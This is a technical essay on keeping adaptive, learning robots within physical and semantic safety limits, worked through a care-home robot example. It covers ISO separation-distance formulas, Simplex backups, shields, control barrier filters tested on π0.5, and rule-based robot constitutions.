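A task limit permits or forbids a kind of job, such as lifting people or giving out medicine. Staff can remember such a rule easily, but it may be unclear which actions it covers. For example, a robot that hands someone a glass of water with a tablet dissolved in it has arguably given out medicine.

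Operating conditions are the places, people, objects and circumstances for which the manufacturer claims a bound. For road vehicles, engineers call them the operational design domain. They belong in E, so they normally limit when the promise applies rather than what the robot can do. They become a bound of their own if the manufacturer also promises that the robot will stop whenever it is outside them. This is a much stronger commitment, because the robot has to detect, for example, that the floor is wet or that a camera is dirty.

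A semantic limit depends on what things are or mean, as in "never carry hot liquid over a person". S is defined as precisely as before, but the robot has to recognise heat, liquid and people to tell whether it is within S. Developers can sometimes substitute a measurable condition. Yang and colleagues propose counting how many of a robot's requirements have a test that someone could run. On their measure, "the robot shall yield to pedestrians" scores zero until someone restates it as a condition on distance. The restated rule is easier to check but covers less, since a robot can keep the required distance from pedestrians and still block the only door.

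### How much room a robot needs to stop

Limits on speed and distance depend on each other because a moving robot needs room to brake. Engineers calculate a protective separation distance, which is how far away a person must be when the robot starts to react if it is to stop before they meet. For a robot that brakes evenly, the formula that Yang and colleagues give amounts to

D = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + ½ v_r T_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

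Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the time the robot takes to react and T_s is the time it then takes to stop. The first term is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. The second is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and the third is how far it travels while braking, at an average of half its starting speed. The remaining terms are margins. *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) explains that C allows for how far part of a body can reach into a sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

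Suppose a person walks towards the care-home robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot drives towards them at 0.5. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 metres before braking and ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 metres while braking. The total is about 0.77 metres before margins, and the person accounts for more than four-fifths of it. Parma and colleagues use a margin of 0.25 metres, which would bring the total to about 1.0 metres. Yang and colleagues use an illustrative 0.33, which would bring it to about 1.1. Even with these margins, the person can still walk into the robot after it has stopped.

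The method is current for factories. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with workers. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares this specification with the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, and reports that the formulas have moved into Annex L of the standard's second part. ISO (2025) labels that annex normative, so a company must follow it to comply. But the same document excludes healthcare, service robots that the public can approach and the hazards of arms that travel on mobile platforms. The care-home robot falls outside it on all three counts, so its manufacturer can use the formulas but has to justify the numbers.

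The walking speed needs the most justification. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a related standard, ISO 13855, sets 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2 for a reaching hand. ISO (2024) states that the standard does not consider running, jumping or falling. Leaving out falls may be tolerable in a factory, but people in care homes fall often. A lower speed might suit slow walkers but would be wrong for a nurse in a hurry. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small, and the same assumption would cut the care-home distance to 0.45 metres.

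Now suppose staff keep telling the robot to hurry up, and it learns to drive at 1 metre per second. With the same brakes it takes twice as long to stop, so the person can also walk further towards it before it stops.

| Robot's speed and stopping time | Person walks | Robot travels | Distance before margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s, stops in 0.15 s | 0.40 m | 0.04 m | 0.44 m |
| 0.5 m/s, stops in 0.3 s | 0.64 m | 0.13 m | 0.77 m |
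| 1 m/s, same brakes, stops in 0.6 s | 1.12 m | 0.40 m | 1.52 m |
| 1 m/s, stronger brakes, stops in 0.3 s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.89 m |

Doubling the speed therefore almost doubles the distance. Stronger brakes would avoid most of the increase but would probably spill the tea. The manufacturer has to decide which quantity to hold fixed. It can cap the speed at 0.5 metres per second, so that 0.77 metres remains correct, or let the speed increase and promise only that the robot will always start braking in time. Under the second option, anyone who remembers the old distance will stand too close.

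China's new standards take the first approach. They recommend that humanoids move at no more than 0.5 metres per second near people, which 北京日报 describes as about half an adult's strolling speed. The article also calls the figure a red line, although a recommendation becomes a bound only when a manufacturer commits to it. ISO 10218-2 caps its "reduced speed" at 0.25 metres per second. Neither figure determines how much room a robot needs. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride. Two humanoids that both obey the Chinese limit could therefore need quite different distances.

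### When the robot has to come closer

Mrs Hall can't reach her tea unless the robot comes within half a metre of her, and the separation formula makes that almost impossible. At that distance, a robot with these brakes could approach at about 0.3 metres per second with no margins, but at only about a centimetre per second with a margin of 0.33 metres.

The alternative is to accept that the robot may touch people and to limit how hard. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) treats both approaches as caps on the robot's speed, one low enough for it to stop before contact and the other low enough for the contact to do little harm. Yang and colleagues give the second cap as

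v_max = F_max / √(kμ), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

F_max is the largest force the body part should receive, k is the stiffness of the contact, and m_H and m_R are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. With illustrative values of 5 kilograms for the body part, 20 kilograms for the arm, 10,000 newtons per metre for the stiffness and 80 newtons for the force limit, the reduced mass μ is 4 kilograms and the arm may move at up to 0.4 metres per second. Padding that cut the stiffness to a quarter would double the permitted speed.

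ISO 10218-2 lists limits for 29 regions of the body. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, it distinguishes between a blow that the body can recoil from and a squeeze that it can't, such as when the robot traps Mrs Hall's hand between the tray and the arm of her chair. The standard is for workplaces where the people near a robot are working adults. A force that bruises a warehouse worker could break the wrist of somebody with osteoporosis, so a manufacturer of care-home robots should not assume that the published limits are low enough.

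### Limits on the adaptation itself

An adaptation bound restricts Θ, the set of values that learning and updates can reach. It can specify which parts of the system may change, how far and how fast. Examples include capping w at 4 and letting the stopping distance shrink by at most five centimetres a week, which would give residents time to notice. Similarly, Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2 requires settings that affect safety to be protected against unauthorised changes and to have checksums, which are numbers computed from the settings and used to detect changes.

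Such limits are attractive because the manufacturer controls the software but not the care home. However, they protect people only if someone can show how they affect the robot's movements. The stopping-distance formula shows this for w, but capping the gain on the X-15 aircraft did not prevent its fatal oscillation.

A change that seems harmless can also increase the separation distance a robot needs. Yang and colleagues note that the reaction time T_r includes the time a model takes to compute. Suppose the care-home robot relies on its model to spot people, and an update replaces it with a larger one that takes 0.1 seconds longer. The required separation distance grows by (1.6 + 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.21 metres, even though the robot's speed and braking haven't changed. An adaptation bound that covered learned habits but not computing time would have allowed this update.

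Sometimes the limit itself changes. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* tracks where workers stand, uses the records to propose new safety zones and speeds, and compares these with the old ones for cost, working time and use of space. The proposals are sensible as advice to an engineer, but if a robot redrew its own zones in this way, d₀ would become part of θ, and "it stops when you come within a metre" would describe only the current setting. The manufacturer could still promise that the zones would never be smaller than a stated size.

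### Proof and trials

A manufacturer can support a bound with a hard guarantee or a statistical one. A hard guarantee is a proof that the robot never leaves S if the stated assumptions are true. A statistical guarantee comes from trials and allows for some failures, as in "the robot breaks this limit in at most 1% of deliveries, with 95% confidence". A statistical guarantee does not strictly meet the definition, which requires the limit to hold every time, but it may be the best available for a semantic limit.

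A series of trials without a failure can be less reassuring than it looks. Yang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 300 perfect deliveries support a limit of 1%, which still allows one breach a day if the robot makes 100 deliveries a day. Trials on the same afternoon also share lighting and staff, so they may not be independent. Assuming a modest correlation, Yang and colleagues calculate that 300 runs spread over 15 sessions provide only as much evidence as about 103 independent runs.

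Those 300 deliveries also tested only one value of θ, so after the next correction they are evidence about an earlier version of the robot. A statistical guarantee for an adaptive robot requires either trials across the changes it could undergo or an argument that those changes can't affect the limit.

Some statistics are easy to mistake for hard guarantees. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and meets its deadline for 99% of them is late once every ten seconds on average. Yang and colleagues say that where safety depends on a deadline, developers must prove that the robot will meet it or show that an independent fallback will act in time.

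Many bounds combine proof and measurement. The separation formula follows from simple mechanics, but the stopping time in it comes from tests. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* calculates a distance from the longest stopping time measured, so it does not call the result a certified separation.

### Four awkward cases

An arm that moves at a tenth of a metre per second and presses with 10 newtons can still cut somebody if it is holding a knife. Spread over a square centimetre, 10 newtons is a firm prod. A blade might concentrate the same force on a thousandth of that area, which multiplies the pressure by a thousand. The robot has kept within its speed and force limits, so these limits meet the definition, but the manufacturer has chosen the wrong S. A pressure limit would help, but only if the robot knows what it is holding, which is partly a semantic question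 for a robot that picks up whatever people ask for. ISO makes a similar point about loads, contrasting a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues.

A robot left in a cupboard all day obeys every limit discussed so far. This is consistent with the definition, since a limit only rules behaviour out, but buyers also need a statement of what the robot can do. Strict limits can leave even a working robot nearly idle. In a 15,000-second simulation by Parma and colleagues, a robot arm under a standard separation rule averaged 15% of its normal speed and completed 41 laps of its task. With one of their own controllers, it completed 994 laps but strayed further from the planned path. Idleness can also be dangerous, for instance if a robot freezes in front of a fire exit. A manufacturer could add a limit of ten seconds in any doorway, but it would then have to decide what the robot does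 when somebody is standing too close for it to move, because the robot could not obey both limits.

Harm can also come from two actions that are each permitted alone. In room 20, the robot moves the walking frame aside to get past, then puts the tea on a table across the room. The resident gets up to fetch her tea without the frame, and falls. Checking each action separately would not catch the problem. The definition can handle it because S contains combinations of state and action, and the state can include where the frame is. S can then exclude putting a drink out of reach of somebody whose frame is also out of reach. Yang and colleagues similarly include the previous motor command in the state, so that a limit can apply to how abruptly commands change. But somebody has to think of the walking frame beforehand, and a home contains a great many such combinations.

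The last case is a limit that holds only on a dry floor. It is still a bound, since "dry" belongs in E, but if a wet floor halves the robot's braking, the robot takes 0.6 seconds to stop from 0.5 metres per second, and the separation distance rises from 0.77 to 1.32 metres. The robot carries drinks, so it may well wet the floor itself by spilling them. At the extreme, a promise that the robot never hits anyone "provided that it works correctly" guarantees nothing. An assumption is fair if somebody can check it and knows that they are supposed to. Staff can keep the robot out of a mopped kitchen until the floor dries, but they can't inspect every corridor before every delivery, so the manufacturer should calculate the distance for a wet floor in the corridors and promise that longer distance there.

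## Keeping a learning robot within physical limits

One way to keep the care-home robot at least half a metre from people is to let its policy learn freely but send every action it proposes through a safety filter. The filter is a separate, much simpler component that does not learn. It passes each action on, changes it or blocks it.

The first controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The aircraft's automatic system then predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system needed the aircraft's motion and a map of the terrain, but no model of what the pilot was doing or why, so it would have done the same with any other pilot or a neural network in control.

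Hobbs and colleagues write a safety filter as a function that takes the state x and the desired action u_des and returns the actual action u_act. The filter is meant first to keep the system safe, and second to keep u_act as close to u_des as safety allows. The methods below differ mainly in how they classify an action as unsafe and what they replace it with.

### Switching to a simple backup

The Simplex architecture replaces the whole controller when something is about to go wrong. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while the systems were running. It has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. On the care-home robot, the learned policy would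 be the high-performance controller, and the backup could brake the robot to a halt.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the robot safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) therefore defines an unrecoverable action as one that would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the backup can't guarantee safety. For example, driving at full speed towards a staircase is harmless for most of the way, but becomes unrecoverable shortly before the robot reaches the top step.

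Once the danger has passed, the monitor can return control to the policy, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. If it does so too soon, the robot may switch repeatedly between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues warn that abrupt switching can wear out motors and make passengers uncomfortable. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until a separate release condition holds.

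Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, tested a safety system on a real four-legged robot whose policy kept learning as it walked. They trained the policy in simulation at a walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, then set the real robot's target speed to 0.35. The limits included keeping the body within 12 centimetres of its target height. A monitor combined the robot's measurements into one number, with 1 marking the edge of the safe region. When the number reached 0.65, a verified "teacher" controller took over for ten time steps. The teacher's actions also replaced the policy's unsafe ones in the policy's training data.

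The robot stayed within its limits in the first 15-second run, before the policy could have learned much, and in the later runs that Cao and colleagues plot. They report that neither the original policy nor one that had learned for 20 runs without a teacher could guarantee the robot's safety. After 20 runs with the teacher (five minutes of walking), they switched it off and the robot still walked safely. They tested one robot on one task, but the test is close to what the care home needs because the policy was changing while the filter was running.

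The teacher's guarantee depends on the error in its model of the robot's motion staying within a certain bound. In their work on a variant called RSimplex, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure can change a system's motion so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. For example, a backup that relies on braking can't stop the robot if the brakes have worn out. Simplex protects people from faults in the policy, so the manufacturer has to deal with faults in the machine separately.

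### Working out what the robot can still reach

A robot still within its limits may already be moving too fast to stay within them, so the monitor must calculate where the robot could end up to determine whether the backup can still help. For example, a robot moving toward a wall at speed v with maximum deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so it is safe only if the wall is at least that far away.

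Reachability analysis extends this calculation to more complicated systems by working out every state the system could enter from its current one. Engineers can map the safe region in advance, which leaves little to compute during operation, but the mapping may be intractable for a robot with many joints. Alternatively, the robot can simulate its backup manoeuvre repeatedly as it moves. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) applies reachability to Simplex, where the switching logic must guarantee that the system never enters an unsafe state.

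Suppose the care-home robot is heading for the stairs at 0.5 metres per second. Its brakes stop it in 0.075 metres, and for simplicity its sensors have no delay. Every tenth of a second, the monitor checks whether the robot could follow its policy for another tenth of a second, covering 0.05 metres, and then brake in time. This requires 0.125 metres in total. The robot may therefore continue when it is 0.22 metres from the edge, and again at 0.17 metres. At 0.12 metres it has too little room to continue, so it brakes immediately and stops 0.045 metres from the edge.

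If the floor might be wet, the monitor has to forecast a range of outcomes. The same brakes need 0.15 metres on a wet floor, so the robot must brake at 0.17 metres from the edge. It stops 2 centimetres short if the floor is wet and 9.5 centimetres short if it is dry. A monitor that modelled only dry floors would have braked at 0.12 metres, and on a wet floor the robot would have fallen down the stairs. Allowing for uncertainty makes the robot brake 5 centimetres earlier here, but the extra margin can be much larger over a longer forecast, because small errors in the model grow with time.

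Keeping a learning robot within physical limits depends on having a safe state it can retreat to. A wheeled robot can stop, but Hobbs and colleagues note that a fixed-wing aircraft can't, so its backup may be to fly in circles. A humanoid in mid-stride would also need a better backup than cutting the power.

### Removing forbidden actions

A robot that learns from reward finds out what works by trying different actions, some of which are unsafe. Shielding prevents it from carrying out the unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put the shield. It can come before the learner and provide a list of safe actions that the learner must choose from, or come after the learner and replace only the unsafe actions it chooses. If the care-home robot earned reward for fast deliveries, it could discover a quicker route through the lounge, but the shield would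 stop it from cutting between a resident and her walking frame.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) computes the list by treating safety as a game between the robot and everything around it. A state is safe if the robot can stay in safe states forever, whatever its surroundings do. Suppose the robot must never share a floor tile with a person. If it is in a dead-end alcove with somebody at the entrance, that person can step in and the robot has nowhere to go, so the state is already unsafe. The shield therefore forbids entering the alcove whenever somebody could reach the entrance before the robot got out again. Working backwards from such states finds traps that checking only the next move would miss.

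Shields are meant to interfere as little as possible. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes them as treating the policy as a black box and stepping in only when the system would otherwise be certain to break the rule eventually. But the move a shield substitutes can look odd. In the system that Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023) tested with 26 people, a shield that rejected a robot's move chose one of the safe moves at random, unless the user preferred a direction that was safe and that the robot rated at least as highly. The robot stays within its limit either way, but a random move gives a bystander little idea of what it will do next.

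Shields work most naturally with a finite number of situations and moves, as when a robot moves between tiles on a floor. Most recent work on robot arms uses a different tool for distance and speed, which vary continuously.

### Slowing down as the margin shrinks

Let d be the distance in metres between the robot and a person, and let h = d − 0.5. While the robot keeps its half-metre limit, h is at least zero. A control barrier function is a quantity like h for which the robot can always obey a rule on how fast it may shrink:

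dh/dt ≥ −a × h

The manufacturer chooses the constant a, which is positive. If the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed v_r, then d falls by v_r metres every second. So dh/dt = −v_r, and the rule becomes

v_r ≤ a(d − 0.5)

With a = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.0 metre per second from 1.5 metres away and 0.3 metres per second from 0.8 metres away. At half a metre it may not approach at all. Even if the robot always drives as fast as the rule allows, its margin beyond half a metre shrinks by the same proportion every second and never reaches zero. Starting from 1.5 metres at the maximum allowed speed, it is 0.87 metres away after one second, 0.64 after two and 0.55 after three.

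The filter changes only actions that break the rule. At 0.8 metres, it allows a proposed speed of 0.2 metres per second but reduces a proposed 0.5 to 0.3. An arm with seven joints can obey the rule in many ways, so at every step the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. The resulting motion is usually smoother than it would be if the robot switched to a backup.

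The choice of a matters because the formula assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A robot that follows the rule exactly has to slow down at a rate of a × v_r. With a = 1 and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, that is 0.5 metres per second squared, and the care-home robot's brakes can manage about 1.7. With a = 10, the robot may keep going at 0.5 metres per second until it is 0.55 metres away, and then has to slow down ten times as hard. Its brakes can't do that, so it stops at 0.475 metres, which is 2.5 centimetres too close. The limit fails because the model of the robot's motion is wrong, even though the algebra is correct. A small value of a avoids this but makes the robot approach everyone slowly.

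### When the person moves too

If the person walks towards the robot at speed v_h, the distance shrinks by v_r + v_h every second, and the rule becomes

v_r ≤ a(d − 0.5) − v_h

At 1.5 metres, with a = 1 and a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the right-hand side is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the robot must back away at 0.6 metres per second or faster. If it can't, because there is a wall behind it or it reverses too slowly, the guarantee fails. A robot that reverses at no more than 0.5 metres per second can't satisfy the rule once the person is within 1.6 metres. If the person keeps walking, the gap shrinks by at least 1.1 metres per second, and they cross the half-metre line within a second.

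No filter can remove this problem, because no policy could have kept the distance. The manufacturer can make the robot faster in reverse, which creates new risks for anyone behind it, or make a weaker promise. The weaker promise could be "The robot never brings itself within half a metre of you", which the manufacturer can keep by making the robot stop early enough. Any determined visitor can break the stronger promise, "You will never be within half a metre of the robot", by walking up to it faster than it can back away.

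Limits can also conflict. Suppose a second person stands still 0.8 metres behind the robot. The rule for the person in front requires it to reverse at 0.6 metres per second or more, and the rule for the person behind allows at most 0.3. No speed satisfies both, so the manufacturer has to decide in advance what the robot does next. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the robot stop when their filter finds no safe action. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, lets the policy's original action through and records the event. Letting the action through is convenient in an experiment, but it removes the protection when the robot is most constrained. For a wheeled robot carrying drinks, stopping is nearly always better.

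### Why the result doesn't depend on what the robot learned

The rule for v_r depends only on the distance, the person's speed, the constant a and the half-metre limit, so changing the policy does not change the rule. Suppose careless corrections raise w, the weight in the robot's stopping-distance formula 1/√w, from 1 to 100. The policy alone would then stop the robot 10 centimetres from people. The filter would still reduce the robot's speed towards zero as it neared half a metre from a person, just as it would have before the corrections.

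If h is positive at the start and every action that the motors carry out satisfies dh/dt ≥ −a × h, then h can't fall below its starting value multiplied by e^(−at), which is always positive. The policy affects which actions the robot proposes, but the filter lets only actions that satisfy the condition reach the motors. So h stays positive under any policy, even one that changes overnight or while the robot is crossing the room, as the definition of a behavioural bound requires. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when somebody changes the main controller.

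The proof holds only if learning can't change the filter or anything it depends on. If staff corrections could alter a, or an update replaced the software that measures d, the proof would no longer apply to the robot. The manufacturer therefore also needs an adaptation bound that keeps the filter, its settings and its person detector fixed unless somebody verifies them again. Physical changes matter too, because a robot that learns to carry six cups instead of one may take longer to stop.

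What the robot has learned still affects how useful it is. The robot with w = 100 keeps driving up to the half-metre line and pressing against it, which is safe but probably unpleasant for the man in room 15.

### Filters on general-purpose robot models

Between December 2025 and September 2026, four research groups reported tests of barrier filters on π0.5, a later model in the π0 family, without retraining it for safety. Most of the testing used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VLSA*. A robot arm has to do things like put a bowl on a cabinet while an everyday object stands beside its target or in its path. Each of the 16 tasks has two obstacle placements, with 50 attempts at each, for a total of 1,600 attempts.

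Hu and colleagues' filter, AEGIS, first uses a vision-language model to identify the obstacle most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object in the camera image, depth measurements give its position, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). A second ellipsoid surrounds the robot's gripper, and the barrier condition keeps the two apart. The filter's calculation takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

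With the filter, π0.5 collided with something in 31% of attempts, down from 83% without it. Another general-purpose model, OpenVLA-OFT, ran without a filter and avoided collisions in at most a fifth of attempts in each of the four groups of tasks. The filter also raised the share of tasks π0.5 completed from 58% to 68%, because the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid or blocked the object it was supposed to pick up. In the group with the longest tasks, though, completion fell from 54% to 46% with the filter.

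The other groups dealt with what AEGIS leaves out. Park and colleagues' filter, KNOWS, handles moving obstacles by tracking every object in the scene. It must also identify the object the robot is supposed to touch, which it does using one small part of π0.5's network that reliably picks out the object the arm is approaching. Agarwal uses five ellipsoids to guard the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, and tracks a moving hazard through the camera image. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space and protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding.

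| Filter | Guarded parts | Obstacles | Collisions without filter → with filter | Tasks completed without filter → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Gripper | Still | 83% → 31% | 58% → 68% |
| KNOWS | Gripper | Moving | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |
| Five ellipsoids | Gripper, wrist, forearm | Mostly moving | 66% → 27% | 63% → 61% |
| VLPSA | Whole arm and held object | Still | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% |

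The rows are only roughly comparable because the groups counted collisions differently. Agarwal, for example, counted any disturbance that moved the obstacle more than a millimetre. If only attempts in which the robot touched the obstacle are counted, collisions fell from 54% to 13%.

Comparisons within each study are more reliable. Wilkinson and colleagues ran AEGIS under their own conditions and found collisions in 27% of attempts, three times as many as with VLPSA. But AEGIS completed more tasks (68% against 56%), and the two completed about the same share without a collision. Agarwal also tested an adapted AEGIS, which collided in 36% of attempts, and OSCBF, a filter that surrounds the arm with spheres, which collided in 49%. He cautions that the filters use different outlines around the robot, so these differences don't show that one kind of mathematics is better than another.

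Averages can also hide large differences between situations. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists results for AEGIS on eight combinations of task and obstacle placement from one group. AEGIS avoided every collision in two of them but only 32% in another. A buyer would need to know which of these combinations the care home's kitchen resembles.

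The tests on physical robots are much smaller. Agarwal's arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues' arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and it avoided both. Hu and colleagues tried two tasks and report that their filter prevented the collisions that the policy caused without it.

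None of these policies was learning during the tests. Agarwal's comparison of π0.5 with a faster, cut-down version comes closest to testing a changed policy. When the hazard moved 30 centimetres and stopped, the filtered robot collided in 22.4% of attempts with the full version and 22.9% with the faster one, while task completion fell by about four percentage points. When the hazards stayed still, collisions rose by 1.75 percentage points. These results roughly fit the theory that changing the policy affects task performance more than how well the robot keeps within its limits.

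### Why filtered robots still hit things

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Their robot still collided in nearly a third of attempts with the filter on, partly because these conditions don't always hold. The vision-language model sometimes identifies the wrong object, and the detector sometimes gets the obstacle's location wrong. To remove stray readings, the system also discards the fifth of the measured depth points farthest from the object's centre, which can cut off part of the object, such as the handle of a jug. Other collisions involved parts of the arm that the filter didn't guard.

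Some measurement errors are easy to allow for. If the care-home robot always places people 20 centimetres farther away than they are, the barrier rule will stop it at a measured 50 centimetres, which is really 30. A manufacturer who knows that the error never exceeds 20 centimetres can set the filter to 70 centimetres and promise 50. A margin doesn't help if the robot fails to detect somebody at all. In one test, the system guarded the wrong object throughout six of Agarwal's 624 attempts.

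Old information has a similar effect. KNOWS updates the position of every object at each step. For comparison, Park and colleagues built a simplified filter that used only the obstacle's starting position. With moving obstacles, the simplified filter collided in 71% of attempts, hardly better than no filter. With stationary obstacles, it did slightly better than KNOWS, though it had the advantage of exact positions from the simulator.

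The delays in these experiments would matter much more around people. Agarwal's hazards move at 5 centimetres per second, and his tracker measures their position every quarter of a second, so they move just over a centimetre between measurements. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in that time, most of the half-metre limit. Wilkinson and colleagues recalculate their safety function 40 times a second, so the same person would move only 4 centimetres between calculations, not counting any sensor delay. They note that a fast obstacle can also require the arm to move faster than it can, as the approaching person did with the reversing robot.

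Better perception would not remove every collision. When Agarwal gave the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion, the robot still collided in 18% of attempts, compared with 22% when it used cameras. Possible reasons include the unguarded elbow and upper arm, commands that stay fixed between control steps, and a model that only approximates how the wrist and forearm will move. His filter also lets unsafe actions through when its constraints conflict. With VLPSA, collisions rose from 9% to 23% when the held object was not guarded, because an arm that avoids a glass can still hit it with the box it is carrying.

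With these filters, a manufacturer can't yet promise that a robot will never touch anything. Agarwal presents his reduction in collisions as an empirical result, and Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical margin without a formal certificate. The care-home limit is easier to keep in some ways, since a person is larger than a milk carton and half a metre leaves more room for error than a few millimetres. The manufacturer could also use dedicated distance sensors and have the filter treat everything as an obstacle. But the manufacturer would have to show how large the system's errors and delays can be, and none of the four studies does this for people.

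### A robot that stays put

A barrier filter can stop a robot from moving unsafely without finding it another route. Suppose a care-home robot is taking tea to Mrs Hall, and its policy steers straight for her table while a visitor is standing in between. The filter slows the robot to a halt half a metre from the visitor. The policy keeps commanding forward motion and the filter keeps blocking it, so the robot stays there and the tea is delayed.

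In Agarwal's tests with still hazards, the share of attempts in which the robot avoided the hazard but failed its task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with one. Wilkinson and colleagues also saw the robot avoid hazards but fail tasks when the arm was holding an object and needed a long detour, while π0.5 kept directing it towards something unsafe in the short term. In one group of tasks, completion fell from 50% to 39% with the filter, although the share completed without a collision nearly doubled. Hu and colleagues report that their filter can also cause failures because it sometimes pushes the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training, such as high above the table, and the policy then behaves erratically.

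Researchers suggest training policies on these unfamiliar positions, giving them data on how the filter has changed their actions, or adding a planner to find a way round. For the care home, a simpler addition would be a timer that makes the robot ask the visitor to move, and then calls a member of staff. A robot that learns from its filtered attempts, as Cao and colleagues' robot did, might also stop proposing the blocked route.

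People may also switch off a filter that intervenes too often. The designers of the F-16 system took this risk seriously. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to make the automatic system wait until an alert pilot would already have acted. Pilots could still turn it off. If care staff can also turn off a robot's filter, and do so because the robot keeps stopping for no obvious reason, the robot's distance from residents will once again depend on what it has learned.

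## Limits that depend on what things are and mean

The half-metre limit still lets the care-home robot reach across a bed with a cup of tea. If the cup passes sixty centimetres above the man asleep there, the robot has obeyed the limit, but one slip would scald him. The robot could also carry the tea over a laptop, or bring a bottle of bleach to a confused resident who asked for a drink and put it down gently beside her.

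*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes semantic safety as many common-sense constraints that are hard to list in full. Putting a soft toy on a hot stove would break one of these constraints, as would serving peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy. Measuring speed and distance won't reveal an allergy, so the robot has to know what it is holding and who it is for.

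### Recognising and preventing

To keep a semantic limit, a robot has to recognise that an action would lead to a forbidden situation and then do something else. An error in either step breaks the limit. Suppose a share q of deliveries would end in a forbidden situation if nothing intervened. The robot fails to recognise a share m of these, and fails to prevent a share f of the ones it does recognise. It then breaks the limit in this share of all deliveries:

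q × [m + (1 − m) × f]

With 100 deliveries a day, q = 10%, m = 5% and f = 2%, the robot carries hot tea over somebody about five times a week. Perfect recognition would cut this to once or twice a week, and perfect prevention to three or four times. If the robot also wrongly stops 5% of the 90 harmless deliveries, staff have to deal with four or five needless stops a day.

Recognition is difficult partly because an ordinary camera can't measure the temperature of tea. Steam is a clue, and so is a record that the cup was filled from the kettle two minutes ago. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that an estimate of danger must connect objects to their states and positions, what has already happened, and how uncertain all of this is. If the robot can't resolve an important doubt, it should look from a better angle, try a small action, or ask somebody, though asking causes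 delay and takes up staff time.

A robot can fail to prevent a dangerous action even when it recognises the situation correctly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a test, AGENTSAFE, in which even models with strong perception refused almost no dangerous instructions. Recognition can also come too late. An arm that stops while holding hot tea above a sleeping man is already in the forbidden situation, so the robot needs to recognise the danger before it reaches over the bed.

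### Rules in plain words

The most direct method is to write the rules down and have a model check them before the robot acts. Google DeepMind calls such a list a robot constitution. Sermanet and colleagues put the rules at the start of the model's prompt and add an image, a description of the situation and a proposed instruction. They then ask the model whether the instruction violates the rules. In one example, the instruction tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model identifies the rule about fire and electricity and proposes turning the stove off.

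Sermanet and colleagues also had models generate the rules, using hospital injury reports and everyday photographs edited to contain a danger. Automatic revision raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%, and the best constitution reached 84.3% on their ASIMOV benchmark. The benchmark concentrates on unusual dangers, and its questions are about whether an action is undesirable, which is broader than unsafe, so the result does not mean that a robot would go wrong in one delivery out of six. The models tested also date from early 2025.

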